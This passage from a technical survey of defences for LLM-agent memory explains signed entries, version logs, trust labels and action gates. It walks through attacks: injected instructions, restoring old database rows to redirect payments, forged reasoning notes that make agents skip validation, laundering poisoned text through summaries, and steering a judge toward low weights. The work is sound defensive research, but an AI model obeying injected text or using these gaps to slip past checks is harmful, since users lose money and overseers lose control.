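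Shkolnikov's scheme has a strict rule too, but most of its misses were instructions about something the system prompt left open. For example, the model was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters and wrote a haiku because an injected instruction requested one. In a follow-up on four misses, Shkolnikov changed "summarize" to "only summarize" in the system prompt. This stopped the model from following the two instructions that came through the user's channel, but not the two that came from documents or the web.

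### Leaving the decision to software

The defenders' other approach is to accept that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text and to limit what can happen then. Shkolnikov's monitor allows or blocks actions based on the labels alone. An exhaustive check of 8,729 input combinations found none in which text from a lower channel could authorise an action or change the task the monitor had set. This guarantee holds even if the model follows an injected order, but it requires correct labels and doesn't cover the wording of the answer.

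Software can also check the model's answer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, whereas a filter in the application's code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter has an easier task than most because the developer knows which secrets to look for. Code has no comparable way to recognise that a headset recommendation came from an advertiser's hidden instruction.

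## Signing stored text and proving who wrote it

When a message arrives, the pipeline can label it by the channel that delivered it, but an agent that loads a note months later cannot identify the note's source that way. The pipeline therefore has to store the source details with the note and protect them with a message authentication code or a digital signature.

### Writing and reading a signed memory

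Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a memory store that signs every entry. Their main aim is to track which earlier texts a new entry draws on, but the signing layer would work without that. Suppose that a shop's purchasing agent reads a letter from a supplier and saves the note "Supplier account: X". The signature on the note would cover these fields, among others:

| Field | Value in the example | What it is for |
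|---|---|---|
| Entry identifier | A unique number | Tells apart two entries with the same text |
| Content | "Supplier account: X" | Makes any change to the text detectable |
| Writer | The purchasing agent | Determines which key the check uses |
| Source hash | A hash of the letter | Lets an auditor confirm which letter the note came from |
| Context hash | A hash of the prompt at the time | Lets an auditor confirm what the model had in front of it |
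| Time | The moment of writing | Puts entries in order |
| Nonce | 16 random bytes | Makes every record unique |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a fuller record that also links each entry to the user's original request, the tool call that produced the text and the permission that allowed the agent to save it.

Each writer, such as the user, the agent or a tool, has its own pair of keys. The private key stays with the writer or with the host program that runs the agent, and a registry on the same machine holds the public keys. Before a retrieved entry reaches the prompt, the pipeline looks up the writer's public key, checks the signature, and confirms that the entry appears in a log of all writes. If either check fails, the pipeline drops the entry.

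The registry needs protection too, because an attacker who replaced the agent's public key with his own could sign entries in the agent's name. Ouyang and Hou's software refuses to register a second key under an existing name and treats replacing a key as a separate operation.

Dropping entries that fail the signature check also lets an attacker remove genuine ones. Someone with write access can't forge a note, but can alter one byte of a warning such as "Never pay account X", and the agent will then work without it. The design records failed checks for audit, so an operator may notice.

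### Why the encoding matters

A signature covers a string of bytes, so the pipeline first has to join the fields into one string. If it simply writes them one after another, two different entries can produce the same string:

| | Content | Session number | Joined string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine entry | Approval limit: $50 | 0071 | Approval limit: $500071 |
| Altered entry | Approval limit: $5000 | 71 | Approval limit: $500071 |

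If the encoding doesn't show where each field ends, an attacker who can edit the database can move two zeros from the session number to the limit, and the old signature will still be valid. Stating each field's length is one way to prevent this. Ouyang and Hou use canonical CBOR, a binary format that permits exactly one way to write each record. It also fixes the order of the fields, which prevents false rejections in the same way as the standard form in sign-c.

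### What a log adds

Separate signatures can't reveal that an entry is missing, so the pipeline also keeps a Merkle log. Every write adds a hash of the entry's identifier and signature to the log. To delete an entry, the pipeline leaves its hash in place and adds a tombstone, a record of which entry was deleted and why. An attacker can still remove a row from the database, but anyone who compares the database with the log will find that an entry is missing and has no tombstone.

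### An old entry restored

In this invented example, the purchasing agent saves "Supplier account: X" as version 1 in March. In June the supplier changes banks, and the agent saves "Supplier account: Y" as version 2 and adds a tombstone for version 1. In July an attacker with write access to the database copies the old row back and deletes the new one. The agent pays the next invoice to account X.

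| Check | Result for the restored entry |
|---|---|
| Signature | Passes, because the agent did write the entry and nobody has altered it |
| Nonce | No help, because an agent may read the same memory many times |
| Presence in the log | Passes, because the log keeps old entries |
| Expiry date | Fails only if the date has passed |
| Version number | Fails if a record outside the database shows that version 2 exists |
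| Latest state of the log | Fails, because the log contains a tombstone for version 1 |

The last check works only if the pipeline has the current log. If an attacker restores both the database and the log from a March backup, the two will still match and the check will pass. The pipeline therefore has to keep the latest root hash, or a counter that never goes down, somewhere outside the backup.

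*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper on cloud applications, describes such a design. The system seals each root together with the value of a counter that can only rise, so an old root comes with an old counter value and fails the check. *Opal* (2026), a private memory system for personal AI, also uses an authenticated record with a counter to reject outdated storage, except when it recovers to a permitted checkpoint. On every read, *MutMem* (2026) checks the signature, the content hash, any revocation and the current version, and withholds the entry if it can't verify them.

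These checks must not block users who want an old state back. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user ask in ordinary language to return an agent's memory to an earlier version. The agent could allow this safely by treating an undo as a new write. If the user restores account X, the agent signs the old text again as version 3, while an attacker's copy still has version 1. Few systems face this problem yet, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

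### Revoked policies that agents still follow

An outdated entry can cause harm without an attacker. Many memory systems mark a revoked entry as invalid but keep it for the record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems with pairs of contradictory policies, one revoked and one current, to see whether an ordinary search still returns the revoked one.

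Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and mem0 did so after the researchers switched off its filter. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, possibly because the old policies used more absolute wording. Agents running on nine models then took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). They never took it when the store left out entries marked as revoked. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37%, because the prompt didn't show which policy was superseded.

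The filter works only if the store has recorded the revocation. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, Zep recorded it in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and the other three systems in none. Zep also doesn't show the mark to the application.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks retrieved entries for contradictions and withholds the older entry. An early version treated the higher-ranked search result as the newer one. On a store without dates, it withheld the current policy, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. A signed time or version number in each entry would have been a better basis for choosing which one to withhold.

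### SMSR's code for every entry

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, combines authentication with a defence against attackers whose entries pass it. The name stands for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval. Every legitimate write goes through a signing service, which computes a message authentication code with a secret key K:

τ = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time).

HMAC is a standard way to make a message authentication code from a hash function. At retrieval, the pipeline considers only entries with a valid code.

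In the tests, an assistant for an invented company answered 15 questions about company policy, such as the largest expense that needs no approval from the chief financial officer. Attackers wrote false policies directly into the database. Without a defence, 93% to 100% of attacks succeeded, and filters for keywords, randomness and unusual meaning barely helped. With the code, no attack succeeded in any of the seven configurations. This follows almost directly from the design, because the attackers had no key and the pipeline discarded their entries before the model read them.

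The server makes every code with the same key, so a valid code shows only that an entry passed through the signing service in a certain session. The code includes no version number, and the check doesn't use any record of later changes, so the restored note about account X would pass. Shen and colleagues make the same point about revoked policies, although they didn't test SMSR.

Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all earlier memories. This would limit replay much as an expiry date does, but the agent would also lose its legitimate memories.

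### Can a filter do without provenance?

Sharma argues that a filter can't guarantee protection if it uses only the text of an entry and the user's question. The attacker writes a fluent, relevant sentence containing a false claim, such as a new approval limit in the style of the company's real policies. Sharma assumes that such a sentence exists for every question, however strict the filter's relevance test. An attacker who can keep adapting will eventually find one that passes, so the filter can't guarantee that the attacker's success rate stays below 100%.

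As worded, the theorem covers every deterministic filter of this kind. That is too broad, because a filter that rejects everything is deterministic and admits no attack. A narrower version holds. Suppose the finance department might really announce a limit of $50,000 tomorrow, and an attacker writes the same sentence today. A filter that checks only the sentence's text must treat both alike, so it either admits the lie or rejects the real announcement.

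The theorem also doesn't show that provenance is the only solution. SMSR's second component gives a guarantee without checking who wrote an entry or what it says, as long as something else limits the number of malicious entries.

### Random samples and a vote

This second component is meant to stop attackers who are ordinary users, because the pipeline itself gives their entries valid codes. With the code check alone, these attackers succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases.

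For each question, the pipeline retrieves m entries, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those. It repeats the draw n times. A second model, the judge, classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the pipeline returns an answer from the most common class. A single malicious entry is missing from most of the draws, so malicious answers should usually be outnumbered.

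If t of the m retrieved entries are malicious, the probability that a draw contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Sharma makes the pessimistic assumption that a draw with a malicious entry always leads to a malicious answer. The attack then wins a majority with a probability of at most

δ = Σᵢ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from n/2, rounded up, to n.

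Suppose that one of 20 retrieved entries is malicious and the pipeline makes five draws of five entries. The malicious entry is in a given draw with a probability of 5/20, so p = 0.75. It has to appear in at least three of the five draws:

δ = 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 ≈ 0.104.

| Entries retrieved | Malicious entries among them | Bound δ | Measured attack success (450 trials) |
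|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not measured |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not measured |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

To keep δ at about 10%, the pipeline has to retrieve roughly 19 entries for every malicious one. The codes don't limit how many entries an attacker can add. Sharma relies on other controls for that, such as per-user quotas and near-duplicate checks. An attacker with several accounts could get around the quotas.

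How the pipeline counts votes also matters. If it compares answers word for word, two malicious answers that both read "The limit is $50,000" beat three honest answers that differ in wording, because each honest answer gets only one vote. Sharma calls this the Consistent Minority Effect. In one run over the 15 questions, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of cases with word-for-word voting and 13.3% with voting by class, using the same answers. The 13.3% was lucky, since the rate for voting by class over 30 repetitions was 37.8%.

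The proof assumes that the attacker needs more than half the votes, but the algorithm returns the most common of three classes. With seven draws, three malicious answers can beat two correct ones and two that are neither, so Sharma's 7.1% bound for seven draws doesn't hold as stated. With five draws, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones, and the algorithm has no rule for ties. A pipeline could avoid both problems by refusing to answer without an absolute majority.

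The judge is a bigger problem because each test question came with the right answer and the attacker's false one, which presumably let the judge tell them apart. A company has no answer key for the questions its staff will ask. If a judge could reliably recognise malicious answers, the pipeline could discard them and skip the vote. A practical version would have to group answers by the claim they make, and the published tests don't show how well that would work.

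### Poison that the agent writes itself

In Sharma's most realistic test, the attacker only chats with the agent, as in MINJA. The agent itself saves the false claim, and the signing service gives it a valid code. The claim was retrieved in all 150 trials. Attack success fell from 65.3% without a defence to 5.3% with SMSR. All the improvement must come from the sampling and voting, because the claim passed the code check.

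The system answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly with the full defence and 90% without it. Sharma reports 80 such trials across four configurations, which suggests 20 for each, so the difference may be a single question. A clearer drawback is that the defence needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

Sharma also compared SMSR with A-MemGuard, a defence that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025. A-MemGuard looks for disagreement between several lines of reasoning. Sharma built a simple version in which the model answers once with its memory and once without, and the pipeline uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. In a store with 20 honest entries and one malicious one, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials with this version, compared with 8.0% with SMSR.

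The lower figure may not mean a better defence. A model has no information about an invented company's policies without its memory, so its two answers will probably differ whether the memory is true or false. The pipeline would then ignore true memories as well, and Sharma doesn't report how many ordinary questions this version answered correctly. A-MemGuard also has no bound like δ.

### Authenticated prompts and context

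Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing from stored entries to the instructions that an agent gives itself. When a user sets a task, the agent signs a root prompt with a policy that lists the resources it may and may not use. Each instruction the agent derives from this prompt carries the signatures of its parent and of the root. It also gets a policy of its own,

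A′ = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D′ = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation),

where A is the set of allowed resources and D the set of forbidden ones. A derived instruction can lose permissions but never gain any. If the root policy forbids access to credentials, a malicious document may still persuade the agent to request a password file, but the software in front of the tool will refuse.

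The authenticated context is the agent's working record, which belongs to one user or agent. After each tool call, the pipeline adds the request's signature and the tool's result to a hash chain. If someone later inserts the line "User has admin role" into the history, the hashes no longer match. The context also has a number that rises with every call, and the software rejects any request that doesn't carry the current number, including a replayed old one. SMSR has no comparable check. The number check might also reject legitimate requests, since two calls prepared in parallel by an agent would carry the same number.

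The chain offers no protection when a tool returns false content. If the agent opens a web page that contains "User has admin role", the pipeline adds the page to the chain as the genuine result of a signed request.

Rajagopalan and Rao claim 100% detection with no false positives across six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive: injection, obfuscation, semantic drift, context poisoning, tool chaining and replay. They list one representative attack for each category and don't report the number of trials, so the 100% could mean six out of six. Several of the examples involve requests for passwords or credentials, which the policy expressly forbids. A payment to a false account would be a harder test, because a purchasing agent has permission to pay suppliers. The paper also lists its protection against reworded requests as cryptographic, although it depends on a language model comparing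 each request with the user's original one.

The system runs on MACAW Security's platform. Rajagopalan works for the company, which has an interest in a good result. The theorems about policies are more convincing than the detection rate because they follow from the set operations. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a policy is complete or correct.

### Checking whether a step took place

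Some false memories concern the agent's own work. In FARMA, a forged-reasoning attack that Karamchandani and colleagues published in 2026, the attacker adds a false note to the agent's record of its reasoning, for example that the agent has already validated a source. The agent relies on the note and skips the validation. Karamchandani and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a plugin with permission to write to memory, so a signature on the note would be valid.

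Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, make the agent's software check such claims against a separate ledger. Only the code that carries out actions can write to it. When a safety step runs, this code adds a record with the value

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁),

where a is the action, x the thing it was applied to, s the number of the step and mᵢ₋₁ the value of the previous record. If the model decides to skip a step, the software verifies the chain and looks for a record of that step for that particular source. Without one, it runs the step regardless of what the model decided.

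Rahman and Kim compared the ledger, called PoEM, with five alternatives. The table gives results for forged notes that a simple filter would miss because they avoid suspicious wording. A skip is legitimate if the step really had taken place.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips preserved, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, a filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 43% | 67% |
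| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed notes | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Running the step every time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

PoEM's 0% result follows from its design, in which ordinary code makes the final decision. Running the step every time is just as safe. Rahman and Kim dismiss this as useless because the step is then never skipped, but it is the simpler choice when the check takes little time or compute. They also infer that stronger models are more vulnerable to forged reasoning, though this evidence is weak because they tested only three models, two of them from the same family.

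An attacker gains nothing by deleting records from this ledger, because the agent then repeats a safety step. But in a payment ledger like CapLease, a missing record could lead to a second payment.

PoEM protects only the decisions a developer has connected to it. The published record has no field for a step's outcome, so even a failed validation would seem to let the agent skip the check. Records also stay valid indefinitely, as Rahman and Kim point out, so the agent could skip the check even after the source has changed. A hash of the source in each record would reveal the change, as with the security check on restored project files.

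### A valid signature on a false note

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that summarises a malicious web page in its own words and saves the summary. In a store with signed entries, the summary would have the agent's valid signature, because the agent wrote it.

The note about the supplier's account has the same weakness. If the letter was a forgery, "Supplier account: X" was false from the beginning, and the agent pays a criminal even though the signature is valid, the version is current and the log contains the entry. *MutMem-V2* (2026), a protocol for verifying signed memories, states that cryptographic integrity "does not imply that remembered content is true".

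Separate keys for each writer let the pipeline distinguish the agent's notes from the user's own entries. It could then refuse to change a supplier's account based on the agent's notes alone. But this rule would also block changes that the agent had learned of from a genuine letter, and the pipeline can't use the signature to tell these from the forgery. With the source hash, an investigator who suspects a particular letter can also confirm that the note came from it, if somebody kept a copy, but the hash doesn't show whether the letter is genuine.

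## Tracking trust through summaries and derived memories

The agent's valid signature on the note "Supplier account: X" doesn't show that the account number came from an outside letter. To treat the note as cautiously as the letter, the pipeline has to copy the letter's trust label to the note, and then to everything the agent writes based on the note.

### How a summary loses its origin

When an agent condenses an outside text into a memory, it keeps the claim but loses the record of its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this laundering and tests how often an attacker can exploit it.

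When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of synthetic cases. In separate cases taken from recorded agent runs, it succeeded 51.8% of the time after content filtering. Because the cases differ, the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the filter helped.

Ouyang and Hou describe a version in which the attacker never writes the harmful instruction. He plants only suggestive wording, such as a certain name or a way of framing a subject, in a document the agent will read. The agent summarises the document and later summarises its own summary, and the planted wording influences each version until one of them leads to a harmful tool call. A filter on incoming text would find no complete instruction. Ouyang and Hou simulate this attack with fixed texts, so they don't establish how often a real model would complete it.

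### Labels that end with the run

Information-flow control, a method from older software security, gives each piece of data a label and works out the label of anything made from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains the two most common kinds of label. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). A result takes the more restrictive value of each from its inputs:

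(T, H) combined with (U, L) gives (U, H).

A message that draws on a customer's private address and a public web page is secret because of the address and untrusted because of the web page. A policy can then forbid payments that depend on untrusted data and block emails that would send secret data to outsiders.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this to agents. It introduces Fides, a planner, which is the part of an agent that chooses the next tool call. Fides updates the labels as the agent works and enforces the policy on each call. If the planner's model read an untrusted page, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would soon block most useful actions. Fides and the similar system CaMeL therefore use Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a restricted second model reads the untrusted text so that it stays out of the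 planner's prompt. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, Fides completed a wide range of tasks securely and was only modestly less useful than systems without such guarantees.

According to Ouyang and Hou, Fides discards its labels when a run ends, so its guarantees cover only that run. If the purchasing agent reads the supplier's letter on Monday, the policy can block a payment to account X that day. But if the agent also saves a note, a new run on Thursday loads the note without the label.

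A developer could store a label with the note, and Ouyang and Hou suggest running Fides on top of their own memory system. Choosing the label is difficult because the model may have had several texts in its prompt when it wrote the note. A cautious developer would mark the note as untrusted if any of those texts was untrusted. If the agent reads email and web pages all day, most of its memory would soon be marked untrusted.

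### A graph of parent entries

MemLineage, the signed memory store that Ouyang and Hou published in May 2026, tries to label entries more selectively. With each new entry, it saves a list of parents, which are the entries that were in the model's prompt at the time. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the entry. The links form a graph of which entries descend from which.

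The trust label is a number, and higher numbers mean less trust: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones and 3 for external. A new entry takes the least trusted label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = maxₚ ( 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p) ).

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a payment note with two texts in its prompt: the company's approval rules (label 0, weight 0.8) and the supplier's letter (label 3, weight 0.6). If τ is 0.3, both parents count and the note gets label 3. If the letter's weight were 0.2, only the approval rules would count and the note would get label 0.

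Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label can't disappear along a chain of entries if every weight in the chain exceeds τ. This follows from the rule, because each entry's label is at least as high as the previous entry's. Each entry's signature also covers its label and list of parents. Neither the proof nor the signature makes the weights accurate, so if a weight is estimated wrongly, the pipeline signs the wrong label.

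### The gate in front of each action

MemLineage puts retrieved entries into the prompt with their labels in special markers. Before a sensitive tool call, such as a payment or an outgoing email, an action gate outside the model reads these markers instead of asking the model which memories it used. The gate finds the entries mentioned in the call's arguments and takes the least trusted label among them.

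The gate also has rules about which sources may supply each argument. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient of a payment. An item on an outside to-do list may appear in the prompt, but can't determine who gets the money. The gate then gives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the gate does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Lets the call through | The account number comes from a trusted bill |
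| Deny | Refuses the call and tells the agent that untrusted content is involved | The account number comes only from the supplier's letter |
| Require user | Waits for the user's decision | A manager has to confirm account X |
| Strip and retry | Removes the untrusted entries from the prompt and asks the model again | The agent plans the payment again without the note |
| Repair and retry | Replaces the argument with a value from a trusted source | The gate replaces account X with the account on a trusted bill |

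The operator chooses which of the last four to use when a call fails the check.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes a similar defence, PPMF, which ties provenance to the specific arguments of a tool call so that an unrelated memory or a reworded procedure can't help authorise the call. In the paper's tests, no memory from an outside source could authorise a high-risk action by itself, and PPMF still allowed harmless actions with confirmation.

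Checking an action's arguments may miss a memory that affects only the decision to act. Suppose a poisoned note claims that a supplier's invoices need no second approval, and the agent then pays one to the right account without that approval. Neither the recipient nor the amount comes from the note, so MemLineage's gate, going by its published description, might not connect the note to the payment.

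### Three ways to estimate influence

Ouyang and Hou describe three methods for setting the weights:

| Method | How it sets the weight | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 for every entry or tool result in the prompt, 0 for everything else | Only a record of what was in the prompt | Labels too much as untrusted |
| Language model as judge | A second model scores the influence between 0 and 1 | One extra model call for each write | The judge can make mistakes, and an attacker can try to manipulate it |
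| Attention | Adds up how strongly the model's attention linked the new text to the parent | Access to the model's internal values | Doesn't work with models available only through a provider's interface |

With the coarse method, a note about delivery times counts as a descendant of the supplier's letter just because the letter was in the prompt. The other two methods are meant to avoid this. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. The weights measure only influence, so a high weight from a trusted parent doesn't mean the parent supports the new entry's claim.

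The evidence for the more selective methods is thin. Ouyang and Hou call the attention method the strongest of the three but leave testing it to later research. Its published formula adds up attention over all parts of the model, so the total would need rescaling to stay between 0 and 1. Ouyang and Hou tested the judge method only with a script that returned preset scores. Their main results use the coarse method, so those results don't show whether a real judge can distinguish an influential parent from one that was merely in the prompt.

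### Five summaries in a row

The preset scores do show how the threshold interacts with the length of a chain. In one series, the judge starts out confident and becomes less so with each summary. The weight of the link at step k is

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹.

Suppose the chain starts with the supplier's letter, which has label 3. The table gives the label after each step for three thresholds.

| Step | New entry | Weight | Label if τ = 0.10 | Label if τ = 0.30 | Label if τ = 0.50 |
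|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Note about the letter | 0.900 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Weekly summary | 0.630 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Supplier overview | 0.441 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Payment checklist | 0.309 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Shortened checklist | 0.216 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold τ of 0.30, the payment checklist is still labelled external, but its shortened version is fully trusted. The weakest link in a chain determines whether the label survives, so τ has to be below 0.216 for a chain of five steps and below 0.441 for a chain of three. Ouyang and Hou recommend at most 0.10 for five steps and 0.30 for three. These limits are lower than necessary because they were the highest of only seven tested thresholds that kept the label.

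A developer who tested only one summary would conclude that any threshold below 0.9 is safe. The example assumes, however, that the weights fall with each summary. The judge compares each entry only with its direct parents, so its confidence might stay the same from one summary to the next. If every weight were 0.9, a threshold of 0.50 would preserve the label over any number of steps.

### When no parent counts

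In the table, the label drops straight from 3 to 0 because an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. This rule is permissive for a security check because the system fails open, meaning that it allows the action when information is missing, and an attacker can try to make the information go missing. Ouyang and Hou call the rule conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge later in the paper that the trusted label is the most permissive one for the gate.

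They tested three ways to exploit the rule, all with a scripted agent. In the first, the agent saved a derived entry without recording its untrusted parent. In the second, the untrusted parent had a weight of only 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30, while trusted parents had high weights. The third used the chain of five summaries. The harmful action went through in all three cases. When the untrusted parent had a weight of 0.50, the gate blocked the action.

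An attacker could also include text that persuades the judge to give low scores. To make this harder, MemLineage passes the candidate parents to the judge as quoted data, tells it that they contain no instructions, and limits their number and length. Like other markings in prompts, these measures help but don't guarantee protection. If the connection to the judge fails, the software assigns a low weight. Ouyang and Hou describe this as safe, but under their own rule a low weight removes an untrusted label, so an outage would seem to have the same effect as a successful attack.

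They reply that operators can choose stricter settings. An operator can treat an entry as untrusted if it has no parent that counts, or combine several methods of estimating weights so that the coarse method catches what the judge misses. In the scripted tests, the strict settings blocked all three attacks. But refusing sensitive actions that rely on entries without parents also interferes with legitimate requests. If a user saves a reminder to email a report on Friday, the reminder has no parents, so the agent has to ask for confirmation before sending the email.

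Louck compared the two defaults in tests with three models:

| Policy | Attack success through summaries | Attack success through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions allowed, clear provenance | Legitimate actions allowed, unclear provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted by default | 78% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Untrusted by default | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The stricter default stops laundering through summaries but blocks every legitimate action whose provenance is unclear. Neither default helps when a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text. For example, a company's own supplier portal may display whatever bank details a supplier enters. Ouyang and Hou call such results semi-trusted, but none of their four numerical labels represents that category.

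Louck's own system, TMA-NM, binds an entry's authority to its original source and doesn't rely on estimated influence. Its perfect score comes from tests that Louck designed, so the result needs independent confirmation.

### Scripted attacks and six banking tasks

Ouyang and Hou's main experiment replaces the language model with a script, so that every run gives the same result. They compared no defence, signatures alone and the full system against three attacks:

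| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with a hidden trigger, as in AgentPoison | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| False task records, as in MemoryGraft | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Harmful content that emerges from a summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

Signatures stopped the first attack because its entries came from a writer without a registered key. They did not stop the other two, in which the agent signed the harmful entries itself. The results confirm that the mechanism works as designed when it has the right parents and weights. They don't provide a success rate for real agents, since each cell is a yes or a no that follows from the script.

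In a smaller test with real models, an agent summarised an untrusted vendor document in one session and used the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action even without a defence. MemLineage clearly reduced harmful actions, but there were too few trials to estimate by how much.

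The researchers also put the gate into AgentDojo and ran six pairs of a banking task and an attack, again with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the default settings, the attack succeeded in one of the six pairs without a defence, and in none with MemLineage. They then deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it treat workflow records in tool results as trusted instructions. With this change, all six attacks succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, while MemLineage stopped all six.

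The vulnerable setting shows what the gate can do when the model doesn't resist attacks, and the default setting better indicates how much a current model needs the gate. Neither setting tests memory over time, because AgentDojo has no sessions that build on one another. The experiment also took its trusted values from the benchmark's correct answers, whereas a real pipeline would have to get them from a bank's invoice records or a verified list of contacts.

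### Following meaning through the log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, April 2026) avoids estimating influence at write time. Its system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log after a run for connections between untrusted text and consequential tool calls. It first compares the text with the call's arguments, looking for shared passages, similar meaning (measured with embeddings of the whole source and of its parts), and a unique code that it added to the source.

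If it finds no such trace, NeuroTaint gives a language model two versions of the agent's history, one with the untrusted source replaced by neutral text. The model judges whether the agent would still have made the call without that source. This can reveal influence that leaves no trace in the call's arguments. In one test case, a search result claimed that company rules required the agent to upload its research to an outside server. That claim changed which tool the agent used, although the uploaded text came from elsewhere.

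NeuroTaint also keeps its labels between sessions. In an example with the memory system Mem0, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint saves the label in a data field next to the stored text and restores it when the agent retrieves the forecast. Cai and colleagues do not describe signing these labels, and Ouyang and Hou object that anyone who can write to the memory could change them.

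Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text really does influence a tool call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, while Fides found 108 and raised 106. Expressed as an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of real cases found),

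F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

the result was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for Fides.

The comparison favours NeuroTaint. Fides is built to block forbidden actions during a run, so it treats any path from an untrusted source to a tool as a risk, even if no content has passed along it. The two systems scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks that test only whether an action was unsafe. The survey by Wang and colleagues marks both as not yet peer reviewed, and recommends more caution about findings in this area than about better-established ones.

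NeuroTaint missed 13 cases, ten of them because the text had changed too much, often after repeated paraphrasing. Long chains of summaries are therefore a problem for methods that compare meaning, as well as for a judge whose confidence falls. Most false alarms were outputs that shared a topic with the untrusted source but didn't depend on it. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of cases found fell to 55%, partly because the stronger model refused some actions before there was anything to detect.

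NeuroTaint reads the log after a payment has been made, so it can't stop the payment, but it can help an investigator find the letter or web page that led to it.

### When almost everything comes from outside

Labels are of little use if nearly every memory is labelled untrusted. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted and public). If every memory from the session takes the most restrictive combination of these labels, all of them are labelled untrusted and secret, including the preference.

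Zou and colleagues propose labelling each memory separately. The system divides the session into segments by source, works out which segments support each memory, and looks for the mildest label that those segments justify. The preference can then stay trusted and public. However, an attacker could blur the boundaries between sources so that a memory gets too mild a label. A single label for the whole session would avoid that risk. Zou and colleagues accept the risk because their design also limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach, whatever the memory's label.

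MemLineage also reduces the problem by letting the agent read entries labelled untrusted. The agent can answer a question from a web page it summarised last month, and the gate intervenes only before a sensitive action. In the scripted tests, all four harmless tasks still worked. A simpler defence that withheld stored memories also stopped every attack, but none of the harmless tasks worked.

The rules for individual arguments matter most when a prompt mixes trusted and untrusted text. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 legitimate actions with such mixed prompts, involving payments, emails, files and data sent to other services. A gate that refused any sensitive action when the prompt contained untrusted text blocked all 13. The gate that checked each argument let 9 complete and kept out all 13 of the attacker's values.

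The vulnerable AgentDojo test shows how the choice of verdict affects the user's task:

| Response to an untrusted argument | Successful attacks | User tasks completed | Calls blocked | Calls repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
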